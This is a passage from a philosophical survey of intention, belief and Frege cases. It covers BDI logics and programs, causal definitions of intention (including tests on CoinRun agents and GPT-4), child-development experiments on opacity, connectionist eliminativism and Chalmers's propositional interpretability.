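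Singh also showed that, under Cohen and Levesque's assumptions, some goals would come true without the agent doing anything. Suppose that an agent has a persistent goal, is never wrong about whether it has achieved it, and never comes to think it impossible. Cohen and Levesque assumed that nobody keeps a goal forever, so the agent must eventually drop it. It can do that only by believing that the goal is achieved, and that belief will be true, so the goal will be achieved whether or not the agent acts. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that an agent with such a goal will eventually form a plan and act on it.

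### Worlds inside worlds

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff took Bratman's view more literally and made intention a basic attitude. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, but their logic replaces desires with *goals*, which are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen.

Each possible world in their logic is a tree with one past and many futures. The branches represent what the agent can choose to do. What the agent does not know is represented by having several trees. For example, a patient who is unsure whether her dentist is open today has at least two belief worlds, one for each possibility, and in each of them one branch has her going to the surgery and another has her staying at home. The agent has separate sets of belief worlds, goal worlds and intention worlds at each time, and the truth clauses have the same form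 as Hintikka's:

- *A* believes that *p* if and only if *p* is true now in all of *A*'s belief worlds.
- *A* has the goal that *p* if and only if *p* is true now in all of *A*'s goal worlds.
- *A* intends that *p* if and only if *p* is true now in all of *A*'s intention worlds.

"Now" refers to a point in each tree, but *p* can be about the future, as in "on every branch, she will eventually have a filling".

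Rao and Georgeff connect the three sets by nesting. Every belief world must contain at least one goal world, which is the same tree, possibly with some branches removed. Every goal world must contain at least one intention world. As a result, people can have only goals they think are possible. If every goal world has a branch on which the patient gets her filling, so does every belief world, because each belief world contains one of the goal worlds.

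Unlike Cohen and Levesque, they do not build persistence into the definition of intention. They add it separately, which lets them describe agents with different degrees of stubbornness:

- A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives up an intention when it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

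The woman planning to visit Paris is single-minded if she would cancel only because of something like a rail strike, and open-minded if she would also cancel because she had lost interest in Paris.

### The patient who does not intend the pain

People foresee many effects of their actions that they do not intend. Bratman's example was a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his running shoes. He also intends to be at the track by nine, so he thinks about how to get there in time, but he doesn't look for ways to wear down his shoes. A logic of intention should distinguish intended effects from those that are only foreseen. Logicians usually test this with a patient who intends to have a filling and believes that fillings always hurt, but doesn't intend the pain.

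Cohen and Levesque's patient believes that fillings hurt and chooses only among worlds she believes possible, so the filling hurts in every world she chooses. They can still deny that pain is a persistent goal if she might change her mind about fillings. If she heard of a good anaesthetic, for instance, she would stop choosing worlds with pain in them, although she had neither suffered the pain nor come to think it impossible. But Rao and Georgeff object that this fails for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. It would be odd if she intended the pain just because that belief never changed.

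In their own logic, the patient could have the following worlds:

| World | Contained in | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief world *b* | | She can have a filling or not, and any filling hurts |
| Goal world *g*₁ | *b* | She has a filling, and it hurts |
| Goal world *g*₂ | No belief world | She has a filling, and it does not hurt |
| Intention world *i*₁ | *g*₁ | She has a filling, and it hurts |
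| Intention world *i*₂ | *g*₂ | She has a filling, and it does not hurt |

She believes that fillings hurt, because they do in *b*. She intends to have a filling, because she has one in both *i*₁ and *i*₂. She does not intend to be in pain, because she feels none in *i*₂. Nor does she intend to have a painless filling, because the filling hurts in *i*₁. She can still use her belief about the pain in planning, for example by bringing a painkiller.

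The nesting allows this because, although every belief world must contain a goal world, a goal world can lie outside all the belief worlds, as *g*₂ does. Without *g*₂ and *i*₂, the patient would intend the pain, since removing branches from a tree in which every filling hurts cannot leave a painless one. The logic thus *permits* a patient to intend the filling without the pain but doesn't guarantee it. It is also unclear what *g*₂ represents, since she believes that there are no painless fillings. Perhaps it reflects that she would be just as willing to have one.

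Even with extra worlds, the patient intends every logical consequence of what she intends, because, as with Hintikka's clause for belief, those consequences are true in all her intention worlds. If she intends to have a filling, she also intends to have a filling or rob a bank. She even intends that two and two make four. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this is a form of logical omniscience. It also makes their account of intention less fine-grained than Anscombe's or Davidson's, since she cannot intend an act under one description and not under another if the two descriptions fit exactly the same acts in every world.

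### Programs that keep a list of intentions

BDI programs, which engineers have built since the 1980s, don't search through possible worlds. They store beliefs, goals and a library of ready-made plans, each marked with the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. A typical program repeats this cycle:

1. Update the beliefs from sensors and messages.
2. Take a goal or a new event and find the plans in the library that are meant for it.
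3. Discard the plans whose conditions do not hold according to the current beliefs, and choose one of the rest. This plan becomes an intention.
4. Carry out the next step of one of the current intentions. If the step is itself a goal, find a plan for it in the same way.
5. Drop any intention that has succeeded or that the program can no longer carry out.

A robot that has to fetch coffee might adopt a plan with the steps "go to the kitchen", "make coffee" and "bring it back", and choose how to make the coffee only when it reaches the kitchen and sees which machine is free. This resembles Bratman's traveller, who decides to go to Paris before deciding to take the train.

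The program intends only what is on its list, so it does not automatically intend the side effects or logical consequences of what it intends. If the robot believes that the coffee machine is noisy, the noise is among its beliefs but not its intentions. Like Lois's planning rule, the program treats two names as two people until it has a belief that they name the same person.

Some developers now combine these programs with language models. The language model can translate what a person says into beliefs and goals the program can use, or draft a plan when the library has none that fits. The program can still keep the list of intentions and apply the rules for dropping them, so people can check what the whole system is committed to. If the language model also decides what to do next, without such a list, it is much less clear whether the system has a separate state of intention.

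### Intention without a third state

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, return to defining intention by other attitudes. They start with a causal model of how the agent believes its actions affect the world, together with its utilities. In its simplest form, their definition is that an agent who does *a* intends an outcome *o* if there is another available act *a′* such that:

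- EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, supposing that *a′* would also guarantee *o*)

The idea is that people who act to bring something about lose their reason for acting once they can get it another way. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he could have the money without it, so he intends to get the money. But he would still start it if something else were going to destroy the car, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

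The definition gives the right result about the dentist too. Suppose that a repaired tooth is worth 50 to the patient, the pain of the visit costs her 10, and staying at home with the bad tooth is worth 0:

- Going to the dentist: 50 − 10 = 40
- Staying at home, if this also repaired the tooth: 50
- Staying at home, if this also caused the pain: −10

She intends the repair, because 50 is more than 40, but not the pain, because −10 is less than 40. This holds however certain she is that fillings hurt, and whether or not she will ever change her mind. The calculation also explains the painless world in Rao and Georgeff's model, because the repair and the pain are separated by the fact that she would gladly have the repair without the pain.

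The full definition is more complicated because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. If she were guaranteed any one of them anyway, giving would still be better than keeping the money. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. They also require that no smaller part of the set would be enough, which excludes the charity's newsletter that Alice receives but doesn't care about.

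Because the causal model represents what the agent believes, the definition can also handle a Frege case. Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he does not intend the pedestrian's death, though he wants his uncle dead. This works only because Ward and colleagues included a separate variable for each way Louis thinks of the man.

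Bratman's video game shows that this notion of intention differs from his. If the player could leave the machines alone and still be sure of hitting target 1, that would be at least as good as playing. By this definition, he therefore intends to hit target 1 and, by the same reasoning, target 2, although he knows he cannot hit both. Ward and colleagues can accept this because they are defining the intention *with which* someone acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. Their definition therefore does not replace Bratman's third state, since the reviewer who has not yet opened the book is not doing anything whose purpose they could test.

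They also propose a way to find out what an agent intends without knowing its beliefs or utilities. An observer brings about the outcome in some other way and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

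Ward and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user, which is a reasonable interpretation. In another case, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. More likely, the added remark alerted it to what the text was about. Telling an agent that an outcome has already happened may also give it other information, and its behaviour could change in response to that.

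## Whether explaining an action requires more than what the belief is about

Louis ran over his uncle without recognising him, and Ward and colleagues could explain this only by using separate variables for the uncle and the pedestrian, though they were the same person. Most philosophers draw a similar conclusion from Frege cases, that explaining what people do requires knowing how they think of things as well as which things they are thinking about. But in *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations*, Almotahari and Gray argue that the laws of everyday psychology need to mention only the things and their properties. They set aside what the English word "believes" means and ask what the contents of beliefs must be for our explanations of action to work.

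### Frederica and her neighbour

Frederica wants her eccentric neighbour Stefani to be happy. She knows little about popular culture and has no idea that Stefani is the singer Lady Gaga. In Case 1, Frederica visits Stefani, finds that she is miserable and tries to cheer her up. Almotahari and Gray explain this by a law, which I will call *R*:

- *R*: Other things being equal, anyone who wants *Y* to be happy and believes that *Y* is unhappy will try to cheer *Y* up.

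In Case 2, Frederica hears on the radio that Lady Gaga is unhappy. She has no special interest in the singer and thinks Stefani is fine, so she does nothing. But Stefani is Lady Gaga, so there is one woman whom Frederica wants to be happy and believes to be unhappy, and *R* predicts that she will try to cheer that woman up. A Fregean concludes that *R* is false and that the law must mention ways of thinking. Almotahari and Gray reply that Case 2 is a harmless exception to *R*, just as an albino raven is a harmless exception to "ravens are black".

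Russellians think the law that ravens are black is worth keeping despite its exceptions. Biologists could replace it with a law about the genes that produce black pigment, and replace "ravens have two wings" with a law about other genes. The new laws might be stricter, but they would hide a connection between these features. Black feathers helped ravens to survive partly because of their wings, eyes and other features, so natural selection shaped these features together. An albino raven is an exception because of its unusual genes, which belong to a lower level than species. Russellians also recognise a lower level in psychology, where they place guises, mental files or inner sentences. On their view, Frederica is unusual in Case 2 only at this lower level.

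Frederica's desire and belief in Case 2 lack *coordination*. Two thoughts about a thing are coordinated if they represent it as the same thing without the thinker needing a separate belief that it is. In Case 1, her desire and belief are coordinated because both are about her neighbour as "Stefani". Almotahari and Gray propose that whenever a law requires two attitudes to be about the same thing, a person whose attitudes are uncoordinated is not a counterexample to it.

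Anyone could save a false law by declaring its counterexamples abnormal, so they need a reason for calling a case abnormal. They start from the idea that explaining an action by beliefs and desires shows why it had a good chance of getting the agent what she wanted. Most pairs of attitudes about a person don't recommend any action. If Frederica believes that Stefani likes tulips and wants Stefani to become president, this gives Frederica nothing in particular to do. When a pair does recommend an action, it is usually because the agent looked into something. In Case 1, Frederica cared how Stefani was, went next door, and noticed the change because she knew Stefani's usual manner. A belief reached this way is normally coordinated with the desire that led the person to look. In Case 2, Frederica acquired the matching belief by luck. "Normal" here means how a mind works when it functions properly,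 which need not be what happens most often.

Almotahari and Gray add that an action is never made reasonable by the fact that two of a person's thoughts are about the same thing without her knowing it. Suppose Frederica also thinks that Stefani is mean-spirited and enjoys hearing about miserable celebrities. Frederica might then ring Stefani to tell her about Lady Gaga. But she would have done the same if the miserable celebrity had been Miley Cyrus, so the fact that Stefani and Lady Gaga are the same woman makes no difference to her reason.

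### Fodor, Braun and the case of Oedipus

Fodor treated Oedipus's case as an accident that psychological laws could ignore, and Braun defended a similar view in 2000 and 2001. Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, point out that both Kripke and Fodor quoted the proverb that hard cases make bad laws. Many readers took Fodor to mean that psychology cannot explain people in Frege cases at all. Arjo objected in 1996 that Oedipus is not like someone who has taken LSD or been hit on the head.

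Almotahari and Gray agree with Arjo. They think Oedipus is an exception only to certain laws, and is a normal instance of the law that someone who wants to marry *Y*, and believes that *Y* wants to marry them, will propose to *Y*.

However, Oedipus also wants not to marry his mother, and he believes that the ceremony will marry him to Jocasta. If we consider only whom these attitudes are about, another law predicts that he will avoid the ceremony. We have to know which of his attitudes are coordinated to know which law he will follow. Almotahari and Gray could reply that we also need to know about a raven's genes to predict that it will be white. But people who hear the story can predict what Oedipus will do from what he believes and wants, without knowing anything about a lower level.

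### Fred hears the same news twice

Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, describes a man called Fred who doesn't know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is Mark Twain. Fred reads in the newspaper that Twain has died and is not especially upset, though he admired Twain's books. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is very upset, because he was fond of Sam.

Fred's beliefs seem to have changed when the grocer spoke. But if a belief is only a relation to a Russellian proposition, Fred had believed that Clemens was dead ever since he read the paper. Heck considers a reply adapted from Braun, on which Fred's new belief is that *his eccentric neighbour* has died. This is a different proposition, because it contains a description instead of the man. But the reply explains one Frege case by means of another, because it leaves unclear why Fred did not form this belief earlier.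 He already believed that Clemens was his neighbour and, on this view, that Clemens had died, so he should have been able to put the two together.

Heck concludes that the grocer did give Fred a new belief, but that its content is the same as that of the belief he got from the paper. What matters is how each belief is related to his other beliefs. Fred can now reason as follows:

1. Clemens has died.
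2. Clemens is my neighbour.
3. So my neighbour has died.

If Fred needed a further premise, "Clemens is Clemens", to connect the first two premises of this argument, he would need another to connect "Clemens" in the new premise with "Clemens" in the others, and so on forever. So people must be able to rely on two thoughts being about the same thing without first thinking that they are. Heck calls the relation that makes this possible a *formal relation* between beliefs, and it plays the same role as coordination. A law stated in terms of this relation can apply to people with quite different inner words for Clemens, since it requires only that each person's beliefs be related in the right way.

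Almotahari and Gray answer with a third case, modelled on Fred's. Frederica hears the radio report and does nothing. Later she goes next door, finds Stefani unhappy and tries to cheer her up. She had met the conditions of *R* since the broadcast, so *R* can't explain why she didn't act until she went next door. Almotahari and Gray say that *R* explains why she cheered Stefani up, but that explaining why she did it *then* requires a "mixed" law that also mentions coordination. They compare the mixed law with "albino ravens are white", which is true and explains something, although albino ravens are not a species. In their view, we can learn what the contents of attitudes are only from laws that show why an action was reasonable. The mixed law is not purely of this kind, because it also explains why Frederica did nothing earlier.

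This position is consistent, but the distinction it draws is odd. "She didn't ring because she thought Stefani was fine" is an ordinary explanation. It makes Frederica's inaction seem reasonable, just as her belief and desire in Case 1 make her visit seem reasonable. It would be surprising if one explanation revealed what she believed and the other did not.

### Representing a thing as the same

Kit Fine, in *Semantic Relationism* (2007), agrees with Russellians that Frederica's attitudes are about the same woman and the same properties in Cases 1 and 2, but he counts coordination as part of their content. We can picture coordination as a line from Stefani's occurrence in the proposition Frederica believes to Stefani's occurrence in the one Frederica desires. Only Case 1 has this line. Fine calls his view *relationism* because neither the belief nor the desire alone determines whether the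 line is there. Heck also relies on a relation between thoughts, but does not count it as content.

A relationist would replace *R* with a law we can call *C*:

- *C*: Other things being equal, anyone who wants *Y* to be happy, believes that *Y* is unhappy, and represents *Y* as the same person in both attitudes will try to cheer *Y* up.

Frederica does not meet these conditions in Case 2, and in Case 3 she meets them only after her visit. *C* therefore fits all three cases.

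Almotahari and Gray think *C* is also better than the usual Fregean law, which would require the belief and the desire to involve the same way of thinking of *Y*. That law can't specify *which* way of thinking, because Frederica would also have acted if she had thought of the woman as "Lady Gaga" in both attitudes. Heck similarly observes that swapping Fred's ways of thinking of Twain and of Clemens would not change the explanation of his behaviour. If only sameness matters, a law can mention sameness and leave out the ways of thinking. Fregeans could point to Perry's trail of sugar as a case where one particular way of thinking matters. Almotahari and Gray accept that such cases might support a different kind of Fregean view, but leave them aside.

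Their objection to *C* is that it includes a detail *R* can leave out, and a true law can be too specific to explain anything well. Pennies conduct electricity because they are metal, not because they are pennies. This comparison doesn't suit *C*, because whether Frederica acts depends on coordination, while a piece of metal conducts whether or not it is a penny. Their argument about how people acquire their beliefs is better. If coordination is nearly always present when it is needed, we can take it for granted, as we take oxygen for granted when we say that a match started a fire.

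### How unusual Frege cases are

Heck doubts that Frege cases are unusual. Someone at a café table in Harvard Square sees dozens of people go by and may know several of them by name but not by sight. The audience at Heck's talks on the subject always included people whose work Heck had read but whom Heck had never met. Recognition also involves thinking of one thing in two ways. Heck once saw a cat outside the window that looked like Joe, Heck's indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe. If Frege cases were beyond psychological explanation, so would be the steps by which Heck recognised the cat. Heck adds that Fodor has since abandoned his view.

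Almotahari and Gray's position is harder to refute in this way, because they don't claim that Frege cases are rare or abnormal in themselves. A passer-by is a problem for them only if an observer has two uncoordinated attitudes that together fit some law. But this happens often enough. Suppose a driver is at a station to greet a Ms Jones, whom he has never seen. She gets off the train and he sees her coming towards him. He wants to greet her and believes that she is within reach, but he waits, holding up a card with her name on it, until she comes over. His waiting doesn't seem to be a psychological abnormality comparable to albinism, since his mind is working well and he brought the card because he expected not to recognise her.

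People also easily explain what happens in Frege cases. Crawford (2012), in *De Re and De Dicto Explanation of Action*, distinguishes explaining what someone was trying to do from explaining what they actually did. Oedipus tried to marry Jocasta because he wanted to accept the Thebans' gratitude for solving the riddle of the Sphinx, and believed that marrying her would do this. This explanation must describe her as he thought of her, so it uses *de dicto* reports. He came to marry his own mother because he believed *of his mother* that marrying her would please the Thebans. This *de re* report explains the outcome without making it reasonable.

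Predictions differ in the same way. Suppose Quine's Ralph, a patriot, wants to shake hands with a pillar of the community. The mayor, who is one, is standing at a bar with Ortcutt, a spy. We can predict that Ralph will *try* to shake a pillar's hand, but to predict whose hand he will shake, we need to know which man he takes to be a pillar. Crawford's distinction shows that what a belief is about can matter a great deal. It also reverses Almotahari and Gray's division of labour, because they hold that an action is reasonable in virtue of what the agent's attitudes are about.

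### When children allow for how someone thinks of a thing

Psychologists have studied when children start to take these differences into account. They usually compare the results with the standard *false-belief test*, in which someone puts an object in one box and leaves, and another person moves it to a second box. Children under four usually say that the first person will look in the second box when she returns, but older children realise that she will look in the first.

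In 1998, Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson tested children with a die that was also an eraser. *Children's understanding of the aspectuality of intentions* (Proft, Schünemann and Rakoczy, 2019) describes a version in which Heinz knows that box A holds an eraser and box B holds a die, but doesn't know that the die is also an eraser. Children are asked where he will look if he wants an eraser. The right answer is box A, but children did not give it reliably until they were six or seven. This suggested that four-year-olds understand that people can be wrong about where an object is, but not that people can know an object as one thing without knowing that it is also another.

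Josef Perner and colleagues offered an explanation based on mental files. In their view, a child opens a new file for each *kind* of thing, such as "die" or "eraser", and must think about the files themselves to understand that two of them refer to the same object. In a 2011 experiment, they told children that Peter had lost his bag and then that Peter was the firefighter, and asked which toy figure should get the bag. Children began to succeed at about the age when they passed the false-belief test. To explain why the Heinz task is harder, Perner's group suggested that the child must consider both the two kinds and Heinz's ignorance, which means considering one point of view inside another. They also found that children did much better when the two descriptions were properties, such as being red and being blue.

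Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues, in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (2015), suspected that the task itself was confusing. Both boxes contain an eraser, so a child has to work out which one "an eraser" refers to. They used a single object instead, a soft toy that was a bunny but became a carrot when someone turned it inside out:

1. A puppet called Susi sees the bunny go into box 1 and leaves.
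2. The experimenter shows the child that the bunny is also a carrot.
3. Susi returns and sees the carrot move from box 1 to box 2.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Susi will look for the bunny.

The right answer is box 1, because Susi does not know that the carrot is the bunny. Of the 60 children aged four and five who took part, 20 did this version. On the first trial, 14 of the 20 answered correctly, and 15 passed the standard false-belief test. The other children usually chose box 2, correctly, when Susi was looking for the carrot or knew that it was the bunny. So children weren't choosing the first box every time.

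A child might have thought of the toy as a carrot with a bunny inside. Rakoczy and colleagues therefore tested 26 more children, aged three to five, with objects such as a pen that was also a rattle. The experimenter moved it in a closed hand while shaking it, so the puppet heard a rattle but did not see a pen. The results were much the same, and scores correlated at about 0.8 with those on the false-belief test, even after allowing for age and vocabulary. In the earlier studies, children did no better or worse when the two descriptions were kinds than when they were properties, which counts against Perner's explanation of why Heinz is hard. Children seem to learn at about the same age that beliefs can be false and that they are opaque.

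### Toddlers who try to help

Toddlers sometimes seem to allow for false beliefs years before they can pass the false-belief test. For example, when an adult tries to open the wrong box, how toddlers help may depend on whether the adult saw the object move. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggested that an early system keeps track of which things a person has seen but not of how the person thinks of them. If so, toddlers should fail to allow for an adult's false belief when the adult has mistaken one thing for two.

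Fizke and colleagues found this pattern in 2017 with the reversible bunny. But Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy, in *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind* (2018), point out that the bunny task was more complicated than the one they compared it with, and that it is doubtful whether the toy was really both a bunny and a carrot. They designed two tasks that differed as little as possible, using identical toy blocks. In both, someone sees a block go into a box and leaves while a second block is lying in the middle of the table. In her absence, the experimenter does one of two things:

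- In one task, the experimenter takes the block out of the box and puts it away. The person returns and sees the second block go in.
- In the other, the experimenter puts the second block away and leaves the first one in its place. The person returns and sees the first block go in again.

In both tasks, a person thinks there are two blocks in the box when there is only one, but her mistake comes from taking one block for two only in the second task. Fifty children aged three to six did equally well on both tasks when asked how many blocks she thought were in the box. They might have succeeded on the second just by counting how often she saw a block go in. So in another study, with 34 children, each block belonged to someone, and the experimenter also asked whose block the person thought was in the middle. Children again did better than chance.

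Oktay-Gür and colleagues then adapted both tasks for 81 two-year-olds, who helped someone instead of answering questions. The toddlers succeeded only when they did not have to take into account that someone mistook one object for two. This result supports the idea of an early system, and it is better evidence than the bunny study because the two tasks are so similar. But a few other experiments suggest that infants do take into account how people think of things, and psychologists still disagree about how to interpret those experiments.

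### Children's judgements about intentions

Anscombe's test concerns which descriptions an act is intentional under. Deepthi Kamawar and David Olson put a version of this question to children in 2011. In their story, a girl sees a police officer drop his keys and gives them back, without knowing that he is Cathy's dad. Asked whether the girl meant to give the keys to Cathy's dad, four-year-olds tended to say yes, six-year-olds answered at chance, and only children of about eight reliably said no.

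Proft and colleagues thought children might do better in a game that mattered to them. Children and a puppet chose toy animals for a farm. The experimenter then revealed that some of the animals were also "Blickets", which would make the players lose stickers in a second game, and asked, "Did you intentionally choose a Blicket?" Five- and six-year-olds tended to answer correctly that they had not. They did less well on the puppet's choices, where the five-year-olds were no better than chance. Four-year-olds in a simpler version said they had not known about the second identity, but were at chance on whether they had chosen it intentionally.

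Some of the children's mistakes may be due to the wording. "Did she mean to give the keys to Cathy's dad?" has a *de re* reading on which the right answer is yes. Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues, in *Children’s understanding of the subjectivity of intentions* (2025), avoided this problem in two studies with 246 children, most aged four to seven. In these studies, a little pirate wants a treasure on one of two islands, and a storm comes up. The children see which island he reaches and say whether he went there himself or was driven by the wind.

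In the second study, with 119 children, the pirate might want a ball that is also a rattle. He hears the rattle move to the other island but does not know that it is the ball. If he ends up where the ball really is, the wind must have taken him, since he believed it was still on the first island. In other trials, he simply did not see the object move. The experimenter asked the children beforehand what the pirate knew and believed, and corrected their mistakes. The percentages of correct answers were:

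| Age | He knows that the ball is the rattle | He does not know that the ball is the rattle | He does not know that the object has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 47 | 48 |
| 5 | 83 | 64 | 52 |
| 6 | 84 | 77 | 71 |
| 7 | 92 | 77 | 80 |

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that children under five or six do not yet fully understand intentions, and that the wording of earlier questions was probably not the main problem. But the last two columns show that children found it about as hard to allow for the pirate's ignorance of where a thing was as for his ignorance of what it was. The delay therefore seems to have less to do with opacity than with working out what someone intended from a false belief. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that children may need to imagine what the pirate would have done if he had known the truth, a skill that also develops late.

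### What would settle the question

By about age five, children predict what someone will do using more than the facts about which object that person has seen. This is evidence about how people ordinarily explain actions, but it does not establish what the contents of beliefs are. A child could correctly predict that Susi will look for the bunny in box 1 by keeping track of Susi's ways of thinking, of Salmon's guises, or of which of her thoughts are coordinated. Even if children do think in Fregean terms, they could be wrong about the mind. As Heck points out, the concept of belief that psychologists end up with need not be the everyday one.

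The results of nearly all these tasks depend only on whether someone takes one thing for two. A different kind of experiment would be more useful. To support Frege against Fine, it would have to reveal a generalisation that depends on a *particular* way of thinking of something, as Perry thought some explanations depend on thinking of oneself as "I". The generalisation would have to cover people whose thoughts are coordinated in the same pattern but who act differently because they think of the thing differently.

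Deciding between *R* and *C* is harder, because Almotahari and Gray accept that laws mentioning coordination can be true and explanatory. They deny only that we can learn the contents of attitudes from these laws, so part of the dispute is about what to count as content. The rest of the dispute depends on how minds keep track of things. If uncoordinated thoughts about one thing mostly come from failures in a system that normally prevents them, the comparison with albino ravens is a good one. If they come from the same processes by which people learn about strangers, look for them and eventually recognise them, there is little reason to treat the driver at the station as an exception, and *C* is the better law.

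## Whether beliefs and desires must be distinct inner states

Davidson's poisoner has two motives, and she may have acted on only one of them. If so, her desires must be separate enough for one to cause the act without the other. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that everyday psychology depends on this separateness, and that the brain may lack it. Interpretationists such as Dennett can reply that having beliefs and desires requires only the right pattern of behaviour.

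### A network that stores sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues gave their own version of the poisoner example. Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. People assume there is a fact about which desire led her to go there.

People assume that someone can draw an inference from one belief and not another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on either belief or on both. People also think that someone can lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the fridge. Ramsey and colleagues called this set of assumptions *propositional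 modularity*. On this view, beliefs and desires are separate states with contents, and one can affect what a person infers or does while another does not.

They then built an artificial neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, weighted by connection strength, and outputs a number. This network had 16 input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. The first eight inputs represented an animal and the other eight a feature, so "Dogs have fur" was coded as 11000011 00001111.

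A standard learning procedure adjusted the network's connections until the output was above 0.9 for ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". The network also gave the right output for two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

The trained network stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any particular place. Each output depends on many connections and hidden units, each of which affects the outputs for many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout, and no part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence, whereas a program that keeps a list of sentences would have gained one item. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but their units and connections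 have nothing in common that a psychologist could identify as the belief that dogs have fur.

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like this, and if such networks are the right theory of the mind and not just of how the brain implements it, then there are no beliefs. They did not claim that human memory does work like this.

### Separate causes without separate parts

One reply is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the network's hidden units when it receives that sentence as input. But the pattern lasts only as long as the input, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though they seldom think about it. The belief may instead be the network's lasting tendency to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that all these tendencies come from the same connections, so it makes no sense to say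 that one of them played a part in an inference and another did not.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that something can be a distinct cause at one level of description without corresponding to a distinct part at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she thought probably had no separate role in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because the disease comes from a change to one letter of a gene whose chemistry is well understood. But her point holds for other cases. A rise in interest rates can cause a fall in house prices, although no particular set of atoms is the interest rate. Egan also cites a small network of Forster and Saidel's in which one can add or delete a single item even though it is spread over many connections. Henry could therefore lose one belief even if his brain did not store it in one place.

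The Clouseau case is harder to deal with. Andy Clark proposed that a belief causes an act if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, answers that this test fails when the person has another belief that would have had the same effect. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

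Egan suggests a better answer, which is to explain stored and active beliefs differently. The beliefs Clouseau has held for weeks may be spread over all his connections. But when he relies on his belief about the train, something happens in him that involves that belief and not the one about the hotel. Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 network could not show such a difference, because it turns a sentence into a number in a single pass and never infers one sentence from another. A network that reasoned in steps would have intermediate states, and there would be a fact about which of them had occurred. The 1990 network is therefore good evidence that stored beliefs need not be separate, but weak evidence about active beliefs.

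Stich also came to doubt the last step of the argument, from "people are wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". This step depends on how the word "belief" gets its reference. If it refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about beliefs, a few mistakes are enough to show that there are none. But by that standard hardly anything exists, since most theories contain mistakes. If it refers to whatever inner state people were talking about, however poorly they understood it, as William Lycan held, almost no mistake could show that there are no beliefs. Phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off, might then exist and be oxygen. Stich suspected that neither account is correct for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is therefore neither true nor false.

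### From active concepts to beliefs and goals

Researchers can record all the activity in an artificial neural network, change one part and run it again, which nobody can do with a human brain. Language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, are therefore a useful place to look for separate beliefs and desires. Chalmers calls the project of explaining AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes *propositional interpretability*.

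He argues that finding which concepts are active in a system is not enough to identify the proposition it represents. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the proposition is also not enough to identify the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents members of some group as often being refused loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

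The ideal, for Chalmers, is *thought logging*. A second system would take a full description of the first one's workings and list its attitudes as they change. Part of the log for a chess program might read:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

No log could be complete, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A log could be limited to the attitudes active at the time. A more detailed log would also record reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Clouseau's log would then show whether he had relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel.

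Chalmers does not assume that an AI system thinks in inner sentences or has separate stores for beliefs and goals. He also allows "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, so that researchers need not first decide whether AI systems have minds. An accurate log of a system's beliefs and desires would therefore not by itself prove that they are separate inner states. Whether it supported that conclusion would depend on how the log worked.

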